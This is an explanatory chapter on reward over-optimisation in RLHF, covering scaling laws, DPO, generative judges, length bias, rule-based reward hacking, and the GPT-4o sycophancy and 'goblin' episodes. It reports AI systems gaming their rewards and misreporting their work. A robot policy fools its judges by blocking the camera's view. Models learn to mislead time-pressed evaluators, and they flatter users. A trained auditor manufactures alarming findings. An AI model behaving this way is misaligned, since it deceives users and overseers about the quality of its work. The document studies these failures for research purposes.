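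Some errors in the reward model even help the policy learn the best answer. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.01, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.30, and all the others have a reward of $-1$. The average reward is $-0.44$, so the best answer's logit grows at a rate of $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014$, while the mediocre one's grows at $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.37$. The policy shifts quickly towards the mediocre answer, and once it produces little else, its gradient almost vanishes. If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer $-1$ as well, only the best answer's logit grows.

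Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily large when the best answer starts out rare enough. Through the same mechanism, errors can also do harm in another way. If the reward model mistakes a bad answer for a mediocre one, that answer can delay training even though its score is too low for it to be the policy's final choice. The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients.

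Experiments on real language models support part of the account. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on instructions with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding the model only when it satisfied both could teach it both. In some other cases, partial rewards worked where all-or-nothing rewards failed.

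They also used the theory to revise ranking accuracy, a measure developers use to score reward models. The revised measure does not count a mistake when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using ArmoRM as the true reward, and the new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to mistakes on improbable answers did not consistently help, which suggests that such mistakes are not the main reason accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicts training results so poorly.

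## How much does quality fall as optimisation continues?

The most direct way to measure over-optimisation is to train several policies to different distances from the reference policy, all against one reward model, and have people judge the results. Stiennon and colleagues did this with summaries of Reddit posts, using a range of KL penalties to train policies against an earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

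Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and then less than they had liked earlier ones. Eventually the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences", so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

The penalty strongly affects how far a policy moves. When the researchers trained policies against this reward model, halving $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19 nats. Their two final policies, trained against later reward models, were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. The most over-optimised policy whose summaries they published was about 250 nats away. In a 48-token summary, a policy at 14 nats makes the typical token it writes about a third more likely than the reference policy would, while a policy at 250 nats makes it about 180 times more likely.

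One of the posts was from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends with an obscene plea for help. All eight published samples contain "negatively effecting", "dumbass" and "pls", whether the post is about a landlord, a roommate or a job. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts, so the policy still used its prompts, but it had learned a style that the reward model scored highly for almost any post.

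Even much milder optimisation makes the reward model less useful for ranking a policy's answers. On pairs of summaries from the supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model, the reward model of the same size agreed with labellers 69.7% of the time. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, agreement fell to 62.3%. But the labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%, probably because the summaries had become more alike in quality. Most of the reward model's drop may therefore come from harder comparisons, not from errors the policy had learned to exploit.

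A fixed formula can be over-optimised too. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, with up to 2,048 candidates, to maximise the word-overlap score ROUGE. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with the learned reward models.

### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing these curves precisely takes many measurements, each with enough human judgements to average out the noise. To avoid collecting so many judgements, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced people with a gold reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). This is a large fixed model whose score counts as the true reward. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT.

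The gold model scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer was labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score throughout. They shifted the scores so the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

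The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. To describe the curves, the researchers used the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For small changes, doubling the change to a policy roughly quadruples its KL divergence, so the square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. The gold reward $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

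The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. In both formulas, $a$ sets the gain from optimisation and $b$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues attribute the shrinking mainly to extremal Goodhart.

The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - 2bd = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R_{\max} = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

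For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\max} = b\,e^{a/b-1}.$$

The next table uses invented coefficients to show the shapes, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-n, and $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
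| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | not practical | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | not practical | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | not practical | 0.02 |

In this example, best-of-n quality peaks at about 1,400 answers per prompt. The whole gain would be lost only at about 200 billion answers, and computing costs would normally stop a developer before that point. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because further training steps keep changing the policy.

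The reinforcement learning curve is fairly flat around its peak. Between 25 and 100 nats of KL divergence, the gold reward stays within 6% of its maximum, so a developer who stops somewhat early or late loses little. The gain falls to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted new results, since many formulas can be made to fit a curve after the fact. Gao and colleagues chose it using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it accurately predicted the gold scores in a later experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from low to high divergence, but the researchers had already seen those results when they chose it. This formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.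 The researchers never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

### Measuring distance in best-of-n

To plot the best-of-n results, the researchers used the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Multiplying $n$ by ten adds about 2.3 nats once $n$ is large.

This calculation assumes that every answer is rare. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula, which researchers had often used as an equality, is only an upper bound. Suppose a policy has just two answers, each with a probability of 0.5. However many answers are drawn, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.91 nats at $n = 1{,}000$.

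Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if no answer has a probability above $\delta$. At $n = 1{,}000$, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if every answer has a probability below about one in 200 million. At $n = 60{,}000$, the probability must be below about one in 720 billion. A long essay easily meets this condition, but a two-word answer to a riddle may not. Points in best-of-n plots are therefore placed reliably along the horizontal axis for open-ended prompts, but can be too far to the right for prompts with short, predictable answers.

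Even when measured exactly, KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n with PPO. In the OpenAI experiments, PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement and for the same deterioration. Each PPO step changes the policy left by the previous step, and some of those changes are unrelated to the reward. Without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that, at equal average proxy reward, human judges rated summaries from the two methods similarly, but the PPO policy was further from its starting point.

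When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to get the same gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher. A KL limit that works for one method, say 10 nats, therefore can't simply be carried over to another.

### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, gold scores were higher and fell less as optimisation continued. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same $a$ worked for all proxy sizes, and only $b$ changed, falling as the proxy grew.

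A small change in $b$ has a large effect because $b$ appears in an exponent. In the invented example, lowering $b$ from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400 and roughly doubles the gold reward there, from 1.48 to 3.01. The initial improvement is nearly the same for both values of $b$, with a gold reward of 0.60 at 1 nat. Early training results may therefore be a poor guide to how far a developer can safely optimise.

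More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the data didn't help either:

| Training data for the proxy | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, used once | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, used four times | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, used once | 0.655 |

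Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. The second and third rows use the same number of training examples, so the improvement came from new comparisons rather than longer training. Larger proxies did not get past the threshold much earlier than small ones, which surprised the researchers because it contradicted other results inside OpenAI. They caution that this may be specific to their setup.

The researchers compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found little sign that the larger one exploited the proxy sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

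In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. It raised the proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their formula predicts that relabelling fresh answers during training would raise the gold score.

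### The same curve under DPO

DPO still over-optimises, even though it fits a policy directly to comparisons and so has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons. They used seven values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

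They also tested two relatives of DPO. All three methods start from the same margin $z$, the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and differ only in the loss:

| Method | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(z)$ |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-z)$ |

Win rates rose and then fell under all three losses as the KL divergence grew. Smaller models did worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from the reference model at the same settings and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it.

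Quality often began to fall before training had gone through the data once. With a weak KL constraint, most runs of the largest model reached their best win rate in the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The policy had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated examples cannot have caused the decline.

IPO held up best, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. The shape of its loss at large margins may partly explain this. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always favours a wider margin, whereas IPO's loss rises again once the margin exceeds 1. But there must be more to the explanation, because SLiC's loss also doesn't favour margins beyond 1, and its results resembled DPO's.

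Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula from the OpenAI study to their results, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The win rate clearly rises and then falls in these data, but the exact formula remains uncertain.

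Developers can't easily spot the decline from DPO's own statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons had almost no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more informative about the win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues favour DPO's coverage problem as the explanation. Many policies minimise the loss, including some that mostly produce answers nobody has judged. They demonstrated this with a small recurrent network that chose paths through an artificial tree, using a dataset that contained a single preference between two paths. During training with each of the three losses, both paths became less likely, and substantial probability moved to some paths absent from the data.

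The mechanism therefore differs from PPO's. DPO never scores new answers, but changing the probabilities of the answers in its training data can still make other answers more likely.

### Judges that reason before they answer

Current reward models are often language models that read two answers and write a verdict. In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested such judges on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as the better one. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from the gold judge's verdicts and then supplied preferences for DPO on fresh samples.

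Some judges gave only a verdict, A or B, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on pairs of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak score from the gold judge.

The policies also lost some of their gains by the end of training. Their ratings fell from peak to finish by an average of 60 Elo points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat its final version about 59% and 68% of the time, respectively. These figures probably overstate the deterioration, because each run had about 47 noisy ratings and the highest is likely to include some luck.

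The decline was much larger in one case, where a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose to 803 points but ended at 501. At the same stage, a policy that used an untrained judge of the same size scored 542, so training the judge no longer gave any benefit.

Judges that agreed more often with the gold judge did not always train better policies. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% agreement trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Increasing the judge's size helped more consistently. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best verdict-only judge was the largest, at 14 billion parameters, although among reasoning judges the 8-billion version did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

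Policy size mattered more here than in OpenAI's experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. This does not directly contradict OpenAI's older result, which concerned the KL at the peak, because a larger policy may have covered the same KL distance in fewer steps.

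Weakening the constraint did no harm over the range tested. The policy's best gold rating rose from 357 points at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$. In the smoothed records, even the policy trained at $\beta = 0.002$ was less than 1 nat from its starting point when its gold rating peaked. A constraint can be so strong that it prevents useful learning, and most of these runs seem to have been in the range where further optimisation still raised quality.

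### What does ten times more data buy?

The OpenAI study found that more comparisons help but gave no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget (the largest divergence allowed), the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

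$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The derivation treats optimisation as a selection problem. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the answers relevant, and the policy must choose one of these using the available comparisons.

Two separate limits apply. The first comes from the budget. For any positive number $t$, the gain over the reference policy can be at most

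$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The limit is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This agrees with the early part of both curves in the OpenAI study, where the gain is close to proportional to $d$.

The second limit comes from the data. A policy knows nothing about answers that appear in no comparison, so choosing one of them gives an average reward of $\mu$. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of these are relevant to a given prompt. The best of that many draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$, which grows very slowly. The full bound is

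$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of this bound, including when the labels are noisy. Their lower bound has $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$.

If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ and the budget is large enough, each tenfold increase in data adds less than the one before:

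| Comparisons | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.83 | |
| 30,000 | 3.21 | 13% |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 11% |
| 3,000,000 | 3.86 | 9% |

A developer with $M$ comparisons would need $M^4$ to double the gain, so one with 1,000 would need a trillion. Adding comparisons raises the bound by a larger percentage when few of them are relevant to any one prompt. If $p$ is 0.001, going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the bound by 25% instead of 10%.

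The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with $\log(pM)$. Ten times more data then justifies about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n means choosing among ten times as many answers. The theory is less useful for setting the total budget, because nobody knows $p$ in practice, and even with $p = 1$ and 300,000 comparisons, the lower bound stops improving at 6.7 nats and the upper bound at 13.3. PPO also uses KL less efficiently than best-of-n, so it would need a larger budget.

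To test the dependence on $M$, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The data ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and covered up to 1,000 prompts. For each of 128 new prompts, a fixed policy wrote 8,192 answers. The researchers let the proxy choose the best of $N$ for many values of $N$, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then fitted several formulas to ten proxies at a time:

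| Proxy size | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noise-free | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

The numbers are $R^2$, the share of the variation that each formula explains. In the noisy version, about a third of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. With noise-free labels, the fit was almost as good for larger proxies, with $R^2$ of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion.

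These results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. They support $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ less strongly, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range the relationship between the two formulas is nearly linear. The difference in fit was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy, though it was for the two larger ones with noise-free labels. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the percentages in the earlier table are derived from the theory, not measured.

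The smooth fit starts at 600 comparisons, well below the OpenAI threshold of 2,000. The threshold may therefore depend on the older models, but the two setups differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The formula describes the best gain a developer can reach, not the fall that follows. It predicts a plateau once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, because an ideal policy would leave the rest of its budget unused. If a real policy keeps raising the proxy score past that point, its gain can fall. The experiments also selected among existing answers, or weighted them exponentially to imitate the best KL-penalised policy, and never trained a policy. The rewards of real answers were not exactly normally distributed. In four prompts that the researchers examined, low scores were more spread out than high ones.

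### What a gold model cannot show

Researchers can use a gold model to measure the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people want, because the gold model's score is defined as the true reward. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

One of their own examples shows the problem. The prompt is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? They let a small proxy choose among growing numbers of answers:

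| Answers to choose from | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly rates the tornado below the sponge, so the experiment counts choosing the tornado as over-optimisation. But it also rates the pothole above the sponge, which is the right answer, so selecting from 30,000 answers counts as an improvement by the experiment's measure.

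If labellers tend to prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong, a gold model trained on their choices will score such answers highly too, and the proxy will learn to do the same from the gold model. Both scores would then rise while the answers got worse, and experiments that measure quality by the gold score would not detect this part of the decline.

A learned gold model, like a proxy, can misjudge unfamiliar text. Raychev and colleagues report that their gold judge agreed with the vote-based labels on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this doesn't show that it is reliable on stories from an optimised policy. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy had the same opening line. The researchers also had a different, larger language model compare stories from policies trained with verdict-only judges and policies trained with reasoning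 judges. It chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The gold judge favoured the verdict-only side, but it also gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share some preferences with those judges.

The summarisation curve avoids these problems because people judged the outputs. Its reliability depends on how well the labellers' choices matched what the researchers wanted, and Stiennon and colleagues put a lot of work into training the labellers. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. However, a short summary of a Reddit post is easy to check, and labellers are likely to miss more when an answer is long or technical.

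## What do policies exploit in practice?

When a bad answer gets a high reward, the mistake may lie in the reward model or in the people whose comparisons it was trained on. One way to tell is to show the answer to a labeller. If the labeller rejects it, the reward model mispredicted the labeller's judgement, and training on more comparisons might correct it. If the labeller approves, the reward model may have predicted that judgement correctly, and more comparisons from people who make the same mistake would only train it to reproduce the mistake more accurately.

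*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known cases by what the policy manipulates: surface features of the answer, the reasoning behind it, the evaluator, or the tools and tests around it. It classes both wordiness and flattery as surface features that raise the score. But flattery often scores well because people actually prefer it, so a reward model that predicted their preferences more accurately would still reward it.

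### Answer length

RLHF tends to make answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain in learned reward came from length alone, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters trained on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared pairs of long answers to questions. In Stack, preferences were inferred from upvotes on technical answers, and in RLCD a language model generated both the better and the worse replies.

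The researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared the average reward in each bin before and after PPO. If 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1 both before and after training, a policy that switches from the shorter length to the longer one gains a full point without improving at either length.

| Comparisons | Mean length before PPO | Mean length after PPO | Gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share of gain not due to length |
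|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few bins contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. The high share for Stack may partly reflect a limit on answer length, which left PPO little room to lengthen answers.

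Longer answers can also be better answers. To see how much the learned reward added, Singhal and colleagues replaced it with a formula that depends only on length,

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. They then used language models that simulate human annotators to compare each method's answers with those of the supervised model:

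| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did no better, or hardly better, than a reward that counted tokens. Simulated judges may favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won less often than the 118-token answers of the policy trained on length. Training on length must therefore have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to write more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

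The bias towards longer answers was much stronger in the reward models than in their training data. People preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, yet among eight answers to the same prompt, length and reward had an average correlation of 0.72. Even after several passes through the data, the reward model gave similar scores to both answers in most pairs. When the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, even in pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. Length seems to have been much easier to learn than the other reasons for people's choices.

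Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length bias by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT this eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The exception was Stack, where training against the balanced reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's, and the simulated judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. Comparisons can therefore contain usable information about quality that a reward model fails to learn when length is an easier predictor.

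### Rewards written as rules

A scorer that didn't learn from people can also be wrong. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that take both images and text, using scoring rules such as keyword checks. They note that although their rewards don't come from human preferences, the same mismatch can arise whenever a reward is imperfect.

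Most of their experiments used questions about images that the model should either answer or refuse, depending on whether the request is risky. One reward, which they call outcome-only, scored just the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. An answer-aware reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, then judged whether each output was reward hacking. The table gives the share that it classified as hacking:

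| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked the outcome-only reward less, but even at 32 billion parameters, the judge rated 54.9% of the outputs as worse than the supervised model's. With the answer-aware reward, average quality rose at every model size.

Adding more information to the reward sometimes increased hacking. A third reward gave credit for visual evidence but checked for it with keywords, so a policy could earn the credit by naming objects without using the image properly. The smallest model's hacking rate was 27.7% with this reward, compared with 25.5% with the answer-aware reward. On ambiguous requests, the rates were 36.7% and 30.6%.

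Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning created new failures rather than just preserving old ones. They cite the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among outputs whose reward rose above the supervised model's. In several settings it exceeded the overall hacking rate, so the gains in reward went disproportionately to bad outputs. But the measure doesn't account for whether the supervised model's output for the same prompt was already a failure, so the failures it counts may not be new. Comparing quality with the supervised model gives better evidence of damage. With the outcome-only reward, the smallest model's average quality fell by 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 10.

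In a separate stress test, one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and every other output lost 1. GRPO had hacking rates of 48% to 53% across model sizes, and RLOO had 67% to 68%. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward is unreliable, but its lower hacking rate may mean only that it had not finished learning. Repeating the phrase is the best possible policy under this reward, and GRPO was the slowest to raise its score on the smallest model. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks the effect of an extreme reward. If one answer in a group of eight contains the phrase, its advantage is 2.6 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO.

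Policies can also exploit automated rewards that aren't rules. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model as an auditor to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. One reward scored how concerning its findings were, and another depended on whether it found a behaviour the researchers had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Comparing two investigations of the same model was more robust than scoring each separately, though the researchers also had to include models with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms rare.

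### When people approve of a bad result

Christiano and colleagues published a well-known early case of a policy fooling people in 2017. People judged short clips of a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the robot's hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges could not tell from that camera angle how far apart the hand and the object were, and the reward model reflected their judgments accurately. OpenAI said when announcing the work that it dealt with the problem by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

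A reader with little time also sees only part of what matters in a text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check each output, which was either an answer to a question about a long passage or a program written to solve a coding problem. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, so they could measure separately how often people approved an output and how often that approval was correct.

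After RLHF, the outputs were more convincing but no more correct. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. Ordinary training against an imperfect reward produced this effect, without anyone asking the models to deceive.

The researchers then trained the model with a reward for correctness. On the reading questions, it earned the reward only if its answer was right, and on the coding problems only if its program passed every unit test in the dataset. Correctness rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, this reward did not improve the explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked the answers as "unsure". A developer who chose between the two training methods by approval alone could pick the one that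 produced more wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the imperfect reward led the models to exploit human weaknesses, while the perfect one had fewer side effects. Their comparison supports this, but it does not show that evaluators would be equally easy to mislead if they had more time or better tools. Evaluators on the reading task could not check everything in a long passage within a few minutes, and training made that limitation more harmful.

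### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

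OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI does not say whether it trained a reward model to predict these ratings or used them some other way.

Adding a signal can change which answer wins even if all the older signals stay the same. Suppose the total reward is the main signal plus $w$ times the user ratings:

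| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total at $w = 0.25$ | Total at $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 1.3 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.825 | 1.5 |

The flattering answer scores higher once $w$ is above 0.5. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what OpenAI believes happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

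Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

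The user trial could not have been an independent check, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just raised the model's score on the same kind of rating. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial, and a larger trial would only have measured the same preference more precisely. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer but did not depend on those ratings.

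OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This suggests that a sincere rating can still be a poor guide to how well a response serves the user over time. A user may give a thumbs-up to a response that calls their plan brilliant and regret the advice a month later, when the rating is already in the training data.

### The goblins

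OpenAI's models also began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The rise was even larger with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language, produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its average response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality.

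OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. OpenAI does not say whether the reward was a learned model, a language model following written criteria, or something else, so the case is not a confirmed error of a reward model trained on human comparisons.

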